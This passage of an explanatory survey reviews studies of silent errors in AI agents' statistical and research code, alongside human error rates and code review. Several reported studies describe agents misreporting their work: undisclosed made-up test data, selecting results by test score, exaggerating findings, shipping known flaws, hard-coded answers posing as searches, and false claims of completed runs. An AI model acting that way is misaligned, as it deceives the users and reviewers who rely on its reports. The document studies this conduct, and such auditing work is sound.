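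A competent statistician given the same request would want to know when the hospital planned to use the model. Claude Fable 5.1 excluded the late columns without being given a time rule. Putting a time rule in the request also depends on the user knowing to include one. Someone who knows to write "predict at admission" would probably notice length of stay in a list of features, while someone who doesn't is likely to miss it there too.

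The benchmark cannot settle this, partly because its agents could not ask for clarification. The form they submitted had fields for the features, the model and the evaluation, but none for the prediction time they had assumed. A good agent might have used length of stay and warned that the model works only after discharge. The warning would have made a silent error a stated limitation, but the benchmark would still have scored it as a leak. Although the request was incomplete, an agent that fills such a gap without mentioning it has still made a mistake, because the user receives a score for a model that may be unusable.

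*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites work in which changing the analyst persona in the prompt shifted the conclusions that language models reached, even among analyses that had passed a check of their methods.

In finance, *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) compared the scores agents claimed for their models with the scores the models achieved. The targets were 20-day outcomes, so holding out random periods for validation created the overlap between training and validation data that purging is meant to remove. In 26 of the 28 runs that did this, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one its model achieved. When the prompt prescribed a validation method with a gap between periods, no claimed score was more than 0.049 too high.

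The agents' own choices varied widely between models. On the later levels of that test, Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in 5 and Claude Fable in none. Several of the Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap on their own and chose a split that avoided it. An explicit rule could therefore help users of weaker models most, but DeepSeek V3 followed the rule about admission in only one of ten runs.

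## Econometric code that runs and returns wrong numbers

Coding agents also make silent errors when the request is complete and has one right answer. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six language models on 40 econometrics tasks. The models wrote code in R, Python and Stata. Each model worked both as a chatbot and as an agent that decided when to stop. The share of correct results rose from 84 percent with the chatbot to 97 percent with the agent.

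The agent removed almost all loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. If nearly all of the agent's remaining 3 percent failure rate came from silent failures, then silent failures would account for roughly 6 of the chatbot's 16 percentage points and loud ones for roughly 10. About 7 percent of the chatbot's finished scripts and 3 percent of the agent's would then have contained a wrong value. A finished script from an agent is therefore more reliable, but a researcher who waits for error messages will miss most of the remaining mistakes.

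In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, Galiani and colleagues reported a rise from 79 to 97 percent. That figure still circulates, for example in a World Bank blog post by Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), *AI is writing more research code*, which adds that every remaining failure was silent. In the current version, which covers six models, most of the remaining failures were silent.

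Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, but each additional correct answer cost only $0.02 to $1.13, depending on the model. Checking the answers will probably cost a researcher far more.

### Three silent errors in a Stata script

Singh and colleagues tested an AI review procedure on three errors that don't stop a Stata script from running. The invented script below contains all three. It is meant to estimate how much a training programme offered in only some villages raised household income.

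```stata
use households, clear
duplicates drop household, force
merge m:m village using programme
* Standard errors clustered by village
regress income treated, vce(robust)
```

The first line loads a survey with one row per household. The second keeps only the first row with each household number. If an interviewer gave two households the same number by mistake, this deletes a real household. Stata requires the `force` option because the deleted rows may differ from the ones it keeps.

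The third line adds the column `treated` from a second file, which should have one row per village. The right command is `merge m:1`, which matches many households to one village. Suppose the file lists a village twice by mistake, first as untreated and then as treated. With `m:1`, Stata stops with an error. With `m:m`, it pairs the rows by position, so the first household in the village gets the first row and every later household gets the second. In a village of 30 households, one counts as untreated and 29 as treated, and swapping the two rows would reverse those counts.

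The fourth line is a comment, which Stata ignores, and the fifth line does not do what the comment describes. The option `vce(robust)` treats every household as independent, but neighbours share harvests and prices. If neighbours' incomes have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what it would be for independent households. The true standard error is then about twice the reported one, so an effect that seems to be three standard errors from zero is 1.5 away. Writing `vce(cluster village)` would correct this. The estimated effect is the same with either option, so looking at it won't reveal the mistake.

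### Why running the code corrects crashes but not estimates

A crash produces an error message, but a wrong coefficient has the same format as a right one. The agent can detect it only by checking the analysis against something else, such as the expected number of rows or a second calculation. Some silent errors leave visible traces, such as when a merge doubles the sample size, which may explain how the agents removed half of the silent errors.

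Revising a script can also turn an error that stops it into a silent one. When `merge m:1` stops because a village appears twice, changing it to `m:m` lets the script run, but nobody has found out which of the two rows is right. In the experiment by Galiani and colleagues, the number of silent failures fell overall, so agents must have corrected more than they introduced.

Choosing better statistical functions doesn't eliminate wrong results either. *DARE* (2026) tested a search tool that helps agents find suitable R functions, using 1,000 runs with the tool and 1,000 without it. Incorrect runs fell from 682 to 378, and runs with wrong numerical or statistical results fell from 358 to 209. Wrong results declined almost as fast as other failures but remained the most common type. Even with the tool, 38 percent of runs were incorrect, compared with 3 percent for the agents in Galiani and colleagues'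 study, so the error rate depends heavily on the tasks and models.

### Tasks without an answer key

A benchmark needs a known answer to mark a value as wrong, so somebody must already have decided which rows to include, how to code each variable and which model to fit. In research, these decisions are a large part of the work, and an agent can get any of them wrong. The error rate in open-ended work is therefore probably higher than the 3 percent on tasks with known answers.

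Errors are also harder to define there. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had agents reproduce a published social-science study and traced many of their persistent misses to decisions the study had not documented. One was how to handle household incomes recorded as 999,996, a code meaning that the respondent gave no answer. Treating the code as an income would be a plain mistake, but an analyst could reasonably either drop those respondents or estimate their incomes. Four such decisions appeared in neither the article nor its supplement. An agent's sample could change by up to about 1,000 respondents depending on how it made them.

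In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) found considerable variation in results among runs with the same model, prompt and temperature. They had six models analyse data under eight combinations of prompt and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They repeated each combination ten times per model, for 480 attempts in total.

Other differences are clearly errors. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), an agent had to reproduce a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect works through an intermediate step. The agent's code subtracted one treatment coefficient from another, leaving out the regression for the total effect and the weighting used to calculate the direct effect. The result is still a plausible number, so a reader would have to know the intended method to notice the error.

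### Fisheries models

Brown and colleagues tested agents on longer analyses in a 2026 article in *Fish and Fisheries*, which Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026) summarises. The agents had to relate fish numbers to coral habitat, fit a growth curve, and calculate yield per recruit, the average catch from each young fish that enters a fishery. The researchers ran each of these three tasks ten times with each of four models, for 120 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and a variant of the Kimi service that sends requests to better-performing providers. All date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

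The instructions ran to several pages and named the methods to use, but accuracy still varied substantially between runs. Some had every parameter right, while others had systematic errors in part of the analysis.

One error kept coming back. In the yield calculation, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the first age class, although the instructions told them not to. In R, the mistake might look like this:

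```r
n[1] <- 1                 # right: start with one recruit
n[1] <- exp(-M)           # wrong: some recruits die before the count begins
for (a in 2:10) n[a] <- n[a - 1] * exp(-(M + fishing))
```

`M` is the rate of natural mortality. If it is 0.2 a year, the wrong line starts with 0.82 fish instead of one, so every later age class and the predicted catch are also 18 percent too low. A plot of catch against fishing effort would still have the right shape and peak at the right effort. Only the numbers on its vertical axis would be wrong.

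The researchers also deliberately left one standard check, for collinearity, out of the instructions. In the habitat task, the predictors were strongly collinear, meaning they rose and fell together, but no agent checked for this. Collinearity makes it hard to separate the effects of two predictors. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of each effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. The model may still predict fish numbers well, but a report that one kind of habitat "has no effect" could be wrong because the estimate is so imprecise.

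### Eighteen analyses of the same eye patients

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the records of 7,802 eyes treated for an age-related disease of the retina. Researchers at University College London compared the model's results with a published analysis of the same records and its R script. The model worked in three modes, from a chat that could not run code to an agent that chose its own programming language.

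In nine of the 27 runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. In the last nine, it followed a plan the researchers had written, and one of these runs failed completely. The comparison below covers one of the three outcomes, how long an eye took to reach good vision, defined as reading 70 letters on a standard chart.

| | Model's own plan (9 completed runs) | Researchers' plan (8 completed runs) |
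|---|---|---|
| Correct sample of 5,978 eyes | 2 | 7 |
| Sample of 5,794 eyes | 7 | 0 |
| Hazard ratio within 1 percent of the published one | 7 | 4 |

Seven of the nine runs that used the model's own plan left out the same 184 eyes. The researchers attribute this to a strict inequality, such as `>` in place of `>=`, which excludes cases exactly at the limit. The script ran normally, and its count of 5,794 eyes was as plausible as the correct count of 5,978.

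This error had little effect on the results. The median time to good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years in all the completed runs. The published hazard ratio is 1.434, which means that an eye's chance of reaching good vision at any given time was 43 percent higher for every five additional letters of vision at the start. Five of the runs with the smaller sample reported 1.075 per letter, which is equivalent to 1.436 per five letters.

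The researchers' plan defined the sample explicitly, which fixed this error in seven of the eight completed runs. The researchers also told the model to leave the number of injections out of the regression and explained why, but the model included it anyway. Eyes receive more injections as treatment goes on, partly in response to how they are doing, so adjusting for the count changes what the hazard ratio means. The ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four runs, roughly halving the estimated advantage of better initial vision, and barely changed in the other four.

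A good plan did not guarantee correct code. The most detailed plan the model wrote also excluded the injection count, but the script for that plan included it. In separate sessions without the data, the model correctly stated the published sample size of 5,978 from background knowledge, but it never compared that figure with the 5,794 in its results.

In one run, the code divided the follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The output contained a visible warning sign, because eyes with better initial vision appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time. The model called this result paradoxical and interpreted it confidently, but did not look for a bug. Of the 17 summaries, the researchers rated eight fully satisfactory, seven as having minor problems and two as having notable ones.

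As in the fisheries experiment, the agents skipped checks that nobody had requested. None tested whether the effects stayed constant over time, which the regression assumes. When the researchers later asked for such diagnostics, 17 of 18 runs included them. The tests showed that the published analysis violated this assumption. Its code also failed to account for some records coming from the same patient. A run therefore counted as correct if it matched the numbers from a flawed analysis.

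The study ran one model three times per condition on one dataset that others had already cleaned. It is good evidence that errors can repeat, but not good evidence of how often agents make them in clinical research generally.

### When rerunning helps

Running an analysis several times and taking the most common answer works if errors are independent and fairly rare. If each run has a 30 percent chance of the same error, the majority is wrong 22 percent of the time with three runs and 10 percent with nine. But if the error occurs in seven of nine runs, as with the missing eyes, the majority will almost always be wrong, and adding runs makes the wrong answer look more certain. *Confident and Wrong* found the same problem in software repair, where GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix in all five attempts on each of 19 bugs.

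Rerunning the analysis would have been more useful with the researchers' plan, where half the runs gave hazard ratios near 1.25 and the other half gave ratios near 1.43. An analyst who saw both results would have known something was wrong. Neither result had a majority, so the analyst would have had to compare the regression formulas with the plan to tell which was right. Changing the set-up can also expose an error that repeats when the same set-up is rerun. All six runs in the Chat and Code modes used the wrong sample, but two of the three in the most autonomous mode used the right one.

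### Reproducible and wrong

Economists call a result computationally reproducible if running the authors' code on their data gives the published numbers. Journals and research institutions put a lot of work into reproducibility. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five of the code and data packages the World Bank checks reproduces as submitted. At the American Economic Association, 31 of 404 conditionally accepted manuscripts needed no changes to their packages.

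A reproducible result can still be wrong. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in *Nature* of 110 articles from leading economics and political-science journals. About 85 percent were computationally reproducible, but 26 (24 percent) contained substantive coding errors, including duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables, and models that differed from the ones the articles described. Since only 16 or 17 articles failed to reproduce, at least nine of those with errors must have been reproducible.

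*Can AI do replications?* discusses an error of this kind in a published paper on inventors. The paper's author needed values from earlier and later years, and built these columns with Stata's `_n`, which stands for the number of the current row. For last year's value, the wrong and right versions look like this:

```stata
xtset inventor year
gen last_year = size[_n-1]    // wrong: the row above, whatever its year
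gen last_year = L.size        // right: last year's value, or missing
```

If an inventor has rows for 2004 and 2006 but none for 2005, the wrong line uses the 2004 value as the previous year's value for 2006. Anyone who runs the script on the same data will get the same wrong column and reproduce the published result. The civil war studies that used the same imputed file agreed with one another for a similar reason.

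### Why human and AI error rates are hard to compare

The agents' 3 percent error rate in the coding experiment and the economists' 24 percent in the *Nature* audit could reflect much the same accuracy, because the first is a rate per task and the second a rate per article. If an article required ten such tasks, and each went wrong independently 3 percent of the time, 26 percent of articles would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

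Comparing whole papers solves this problem but creates others. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an *Economist* article about APE, a project in which AI agents write economics papers. An AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 APE papers. In a separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, several AI models and a human reviewer found a grave error in one in ten. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. The checkers and procedures were different, and "severe" may not mean the same as "grave". The journal papers had also passed peer review, so they don't represent everything economists write.

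The human error rate can change enormously depending on what counts as an error. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow on 4,452 published replication packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent). A recomputed number can differ from the printed one without affecting a conclusion, so this figure does not contradict the 24 percent in the audit.

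A fair comparison would give economists and agents the same data and question, and have reviewers grade the analyses without knowing who wrote them. The World Bank's coding test for research assistants comes closer to this than most, because human applicants take it too. Agents scored 77 to 81 percent on it, though Singh and colleagues found the agents' code complex and the reasons for their analytical choices unclear.

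## Automated research systems and what their papers leave out

An automated research system is an agent that proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper, so its user may read only the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, compared the papers of two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, with the code and logs behind them. In some runs, the system tested its method on data it had made up and did not disclose this in the paper.

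### A task with a known ceiling

Language models have probably seen most public datasets during training, so a system that does well on one may be remembering the answers. To rule this out, Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each case is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the row's correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the correct label might be "accept" only for rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Because the researchers generate the data, they control how hard the rule is and how many labels are wrong.

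They used wrong labels to test whether the systems peeked at the test data. From 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test cases, they picked 20 or 30 percent at random and flipped the labels, either in all three parts or only in the validation and test data. If a classifier gets a share `a` of the true labels right and a share `x` of the labels is flipped, its expected accuracy is

```text
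a × (1 − x) + (1 − a) × x
```

With 20 percent of the labels flipped, a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly scores 80 percent, and one that is right 95 percent of the time scores 77 percent. Nobody can predict which labels the researchers flipped, so a score well above 80 percent means that the system used the test labels or tested on other data.

The ceiling reveals peeking only when peeking lifts a score above it. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60 percent, so peeking could have added ten points to any of those scores without taking it above the ceiling.

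### Undisclosed changes to the data

Luo and colleagues found that neither system looked at the test data. Agent Laboratory once scored 71 percent, above the ceiling of 70 percent, but its code used only part of the benchmark. In a random sample of 500 cases, the share of flipped labels typically varies by about two percentage points, so chance could easily explain the extra point.

In another run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset, citing faster training or prototyping in its logs. That run scored 66 percent, below the ceiling of 70, so the score would not have looked suspicious. Neither paper disclosed the change.

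The AI Scientist v2 sampled from the supplied data or generated new data in five of its 20 runs, although its prompt included a script for loading the full dataset. Two of those runs scored 80.3 and 97.5 percent, and the other three scored 100 percent. With a fifth of the labels wrong, a perfect score on even 20 cases would occur about 1 percent of the time, so those three runs almost certainly used new data without the noise. Luo and colleagues had given the system the ceiling as the best known result, so its method appeared to beat that result by up to 30 points. The system's papers sometimes omitted what data it had used.

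A score from made-up test data doesn't measure performance on the benchmark the user asked about, and someone who reads only the paper cannot tell that the data was made up. This is not leakage, because the model learns nothing about the real test cases.

### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. That step can see the test results. In simplified form, the difference is:

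```python
best = max(runs, key=lambda r: r.test_accuracy)         # wrong: the test data choose
best = max(runs, key=lambda r: r.validation_accuracy)   # right: the test data only measure
print(best.test_accuracy)
```

Choosing a model by its test score is a form of leakage, but Luo and colleagues treat it separately as post-hoc selection bias. They found that the systems did not peek while building each model, which does not rule out choosing among the finished models by test score.

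Researchers tested whether an automated research system's scoring step used the test results. They collected 20 research projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed, so the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. They ran the selection ten times per project on each version. A system that ignored the test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions.

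| Candidate, ranked by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original version, but chose it in 98 of 200 trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less, and it still chose the best-validated candidate most often. A careful researcher might also distrust a model that does well in validation and badly on the test, but after switching models for that reason, the researcher can no longer use the test data as an independent check.

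The experiment shows which candidates the systems prefer, not how much the preference inflates their results. Suppose five models are all right 70 percent of the time. On 1,000 test cases, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. By the same reasoning as for backtests, the best of five independent scores lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth, so the system would report 71.7 percent. The inflation depends heavily on the size of the test:

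| Test cases | Best of 5 models, reported accuracy | Best of 50 models, reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.3% | 80.3% |
| 500 | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| 1,000 | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| 10,000 | 70.5% | 71.0% |

Models tested on the same cases tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces these figures. Picking the best score would do little harm on the full 10,000 cases, but it does several times more harm when a system first quietly cuts the test data to 500.

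Newer agents also select results without properly disclosing it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The agents in the test made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed selection that went beyond the task, little of the claimed improvement remained.

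### Choosing datasets and metrics

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave each system 20 versions of the symbol task and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered, in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty when given only the names. When it was also given the best known score for each version, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 percent.

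Luo and colleagues also defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then added label errors that lowered one measure more than the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where it was listed first, including those where it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead. The researchers found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look better.

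Arbitrary choices can still mislead, because when a paper reports results on four datasets, readers usually assume the researchers had a reason for choosing them.

### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could detect these problems by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit the systems' projects. For each of four problems, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

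| Problem | Material | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Paper alone | 45.5% | 47% | 56% |
| Leakage | Paper, logs and code | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Selection by test score | Paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Selection by test score | Paper, logs and code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | Paper alone | 51.4% | 47% | 44% |
| All four | Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

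The leakage result partly follows from the design. Neither system had leaked test data into training, so the researchers added the leaks by hand. They changed the code to include the test data in the training data and altered the logs to match, but they do not mention changing the papers. If they left the papers unchanged, the auditor had nothing to find in the text and could only score near 50 percent. Real leaks often leave the paper just as uninformative, as the civil war studies showed, but some produce suspiciously high model performance.

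Giving the auditor the logs and code, which showed the experiments that the paper had left out, doubled its recall for selection and barely changed the false positive rate. The true benefit may be larger, because the published prompt for selection ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a leftover from the leakage prompt. If the auditor received that question, it may have answered "no" for papers with selected results but no data leakage in the usual sense.

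An accuracy of 74 percent is also less useful than it seems when most papers are sound. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these problems, an auditor with these average rates would flag 78 of them along with 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22 percent of its warnings would be correct. A newer model might do better, but it would still need the logs to detect unreported experiments.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for AI-generated papers. Some developers already use such records to review their systems' work. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that produced 166 papers. Under its review standard, reviewers check each manuscript against the code, experiment logs and raw data.

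### A diagnosis of 100 research tasks

The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested ran on models available in 2025. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, published in August 2026, examined 800 runs in which eight newer combinations of agent and model each attempted 100 tasks from published science. Each task describes earlier findings and a problem they left open, but withholds the published answer. Seventy of the tasks give the agent no score to optimize.

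An AI judge examined each run's code, logs, data and report, and had to support every fault with evidence such as a file name or log line. It sorted the faults into 45 patterns. Two of the most common were exaggerating findings while concealing negative results, in 78.1 percent of runs, and circular validation, in 69.0 percent.

Circular validation means testing a claim on data that cannot contradict it, or relying on an unintended shortcut. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash was meant to compare predictors of heart disease. It wrote a program to simulate patients and then tested the predictors on them. An invented example shows the flaw:

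```python
risk = 0.9 * marker_a + 0.3 * marker_b            # the agent decides that A matters more
sick = rng.random(n) < 1 / (1 + np.exp(-risk))    # it simulates patients accordingly
roc_auc_score(sick, marker_a)                     # and "finds" that A predicts better
roc_auc_score(sick, marker_b)
```

If the two markers vary independently and by the same amount, A will win in any large sample. Splitting the patients into training and test data doesn't help, because both parts come from the same formula. The benchmark counts leakage as a separate pattern, so the 69.0 percent is not a leakage rate.

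In a run on forecasting energy demand in buildings, an agent reported in its abstract that a simple model had 22.4 percent less error than a neural network. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6 percent of the variation, while the agent itself considered more than 60 percent typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the abstract unchanged. In 82.5 percent of runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw and delivered the work without fixing it.

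Access to the code may not be enough to catch a bad run. In a task on quantum error correction, the agent was supposed to search for the best solution. Its program did contain a search, but it worked roughly like this:

```python
solution = STORED_ANSWER
if os.environ.get("RUN_SEARCH") == "1":    # off unless somebody turns it on
    solution = search()
```

The evaluation never turned the search on, so the program returned the stored answer. A reviewer who saw only that the code included a suitable search would have approved it.

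The 45 patterns include many problems besides code errors, such as reading too little literature, rediscovering known results and sticking to one hypothesis. The average run had about 16 of them, so the high percentages partly reflect a long and demanding list. Engineering problems made up only 7.9 percent of faults. This is consistent with the expectation that agents fix obvious failures and leave silent ones, although the engineering group also includes some silent ones, such as data in the wrong units. The share of runs with invented results ranged from 3 of 100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max.

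The judge's labels are fairly reliable on average. In 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, 85 percent of the faults the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found 81 percent of the faults the experts had identified. The study does not give these rates for each pattern, so the error in the figures of 69.0 and 78.1 percent is unknown. The agents also ran under limits on time and computation, which may have led to some of the shortcuts.

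### Papers that contradict their own records

*Into the Unknown* gave its agents no time limit and up to five further chances to review their work and continue. Scientists, nearly all of them from U.S. national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and set conditions for a good follow-up. Nine agents attempted each one, and 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed the integrity check. No paper met all the scientists' conditions.

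GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times, using the paper, code and logs. An item on the integrity checklist counted as passed if at least three of the four gradings agreed, and a single failed item was enough to fail the paper. The judge recorded these kinds of failure, and many papers had several:

| Integrity failure | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
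| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 |

Only the fourth row is leakage. A paper with flawless code could still fail because it describes the work incorrectly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who re-analysed the judgments, cite examples such as a paper that reports 400 passes through the training data when only 320 were logged, or ten repetitions when the agent ran nine.

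The strictness of the rule does not explain most of this result, because 104 papers still failed when they needed to pass only 90 percent of the items. A strict rule can still fail a lot of fairly good work. With about 18 items per paper, about 60 percent of papers would fail at least one item if each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing. GPT-6-Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed.

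Some false claims began with a check that the agent had written badly. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the list of runs to launch. It then used the same list to check whether it had finished:

```python
all(finished(run) for run in launch_list)    # True: 41 of 41
all(finished(run) for run in plan)           # False: four runs never started
```

The agent relied on the first check in its later reviews, so the missing experiments stayed missing.

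Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers to their sources. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. For 47 of these, the value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as a different run or metric. They conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong experiment rather than invent them.

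This conclusion is weaker than the count suggests. When reported numbers were shifted by seven in the last decimal place, 88 percent of the altered values still matched something in the files, so most invented numbers would have a match too. For example, one reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Other cases are more convincing. In one, a paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline.

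The total of 114 also depends on the judge, GPT-6-Astra, which was the same model as the most successful agent. The benchmark's developers compared the judge's grades with scientists' opinions of some of the papers, but the scientists had assessed the research, not whether each paper matched its logs. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same checklist, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents using openly available models.

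## What human code reviewers find and miss

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell find about 60 percent of its errors, on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Spreadsheet inspection is the closest thing to a well-studied test of how well people check data analyses, because a wrong formula usually produces a plausible number instead of a crash.

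### Inspecting spreadsheets

Most of these experiments used seeded errors, which may be easier to find than the ones people make by accident. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used natural errors instead. Business students had built spreadsheets to forecast a company's income over two years. Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, knowing only that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56 percent, which is close to the rate for seeded errors.

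The inspectors found 69 percent of execution errors, where someone had the right formula in mind but typed it wrongly, and only 48 percent of planning errors, where the intended formula was wrong. There were only 16 execution errors, so the gap is uncertain, but Aurigemma and Panko give a good reason to expect one. A typing mistake often leaves something visibly odd in the spreadsheet, while a planning mistake may not. Most leaks are planning errors, such as when an analyst plans to select columns using all the cases and codes that plan correctly.

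Detection also depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Anderson in which 65 people, with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience, looked for 15 seeded errors. They found 37 percent on average. Some of the results were:

| Seeded error | People who found it |
|---|---|
| A variable is missing from the formula | 58% |
| A sum includes extra cells | 57% |
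| A formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| A number is stored as text | 15% |
| An error in `VLOOKUP`, which fetches values from another table | 6% |

Almost everyone missed the last error, which is the one most similar to a bad merge in analysis code. Panko considers omissions especially hard to find, but the missing variable was one of the easiest errors to find in this experiment. An error's category alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find.

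In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, described in Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. Accountants did slightly better than business students.

People also underestimate how likely they are to have made an error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that students who had just built a spreadsheet put the chance at a median of 10 percent, but 86 percent of them had made an error. Panko also doubts the value of checking whether results look reasonable, and calls this a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little or nothing.

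### What code reviews find

Reading code carefully can find more faults than testing it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for 34 faults in four small programs. They used three methods:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
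- In functional testing, they chose inputs based on the specification and checked the outputs.
- In structural testing, they wrote tests until every statement had run at least once.

The professionals found the most faults by reading the code. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both found more faults than structural testing. In the other group, the methods did not differ. Readers also estimated most accurately how many faults they had found.

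This is encouraging for catching silent errors, which often pass every test. But the readers had a written specification to compare the code with. If a specification asks for a model that predicts loan defaults from the customer table, a program with data leakage may fully meet it.

Programmers today rarely read code so thoroughly. In modern code review, one or a few colleagues look at a proposed change and comment on it before it goes into the main program. Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. People said they did reviews mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. They also helped people learn from each other and keep track of what their team was doing.

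Most defects that reviewers find concern how easy the code is to understand and change. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75 percent did not affect the software's visible behavior. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same ratio in more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects.

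These figures cover only the problems reviewers found, not all the problems in the code. If the code had few functional faults, even perfect reviewers would mostly comment on style. Still, a long list of review comments is poor evidence that anyone checked the method. A reviewer can suggest a clearer name for `X_scaled` and ask for a shorter function without considering which rows the code used to compute the scaling.

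### Flaws that reviewers must think to look for

Two security experiments show how much reviewers' findings depend on what they have in mind. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code accepted user input without checking it, and each participant saw one of two versions of this flaw.

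In the first version, the program pasted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in a command of their own. This is SQL injection, which appears in textbooks and even in popular culture. In the second version, the program accepted a number without checking its range. In Python, such a flaw might look like this:

```python
def request_leave(employee, days):
    employee.days_left -= days       # a request for -5 days adds 5 days of leave
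```

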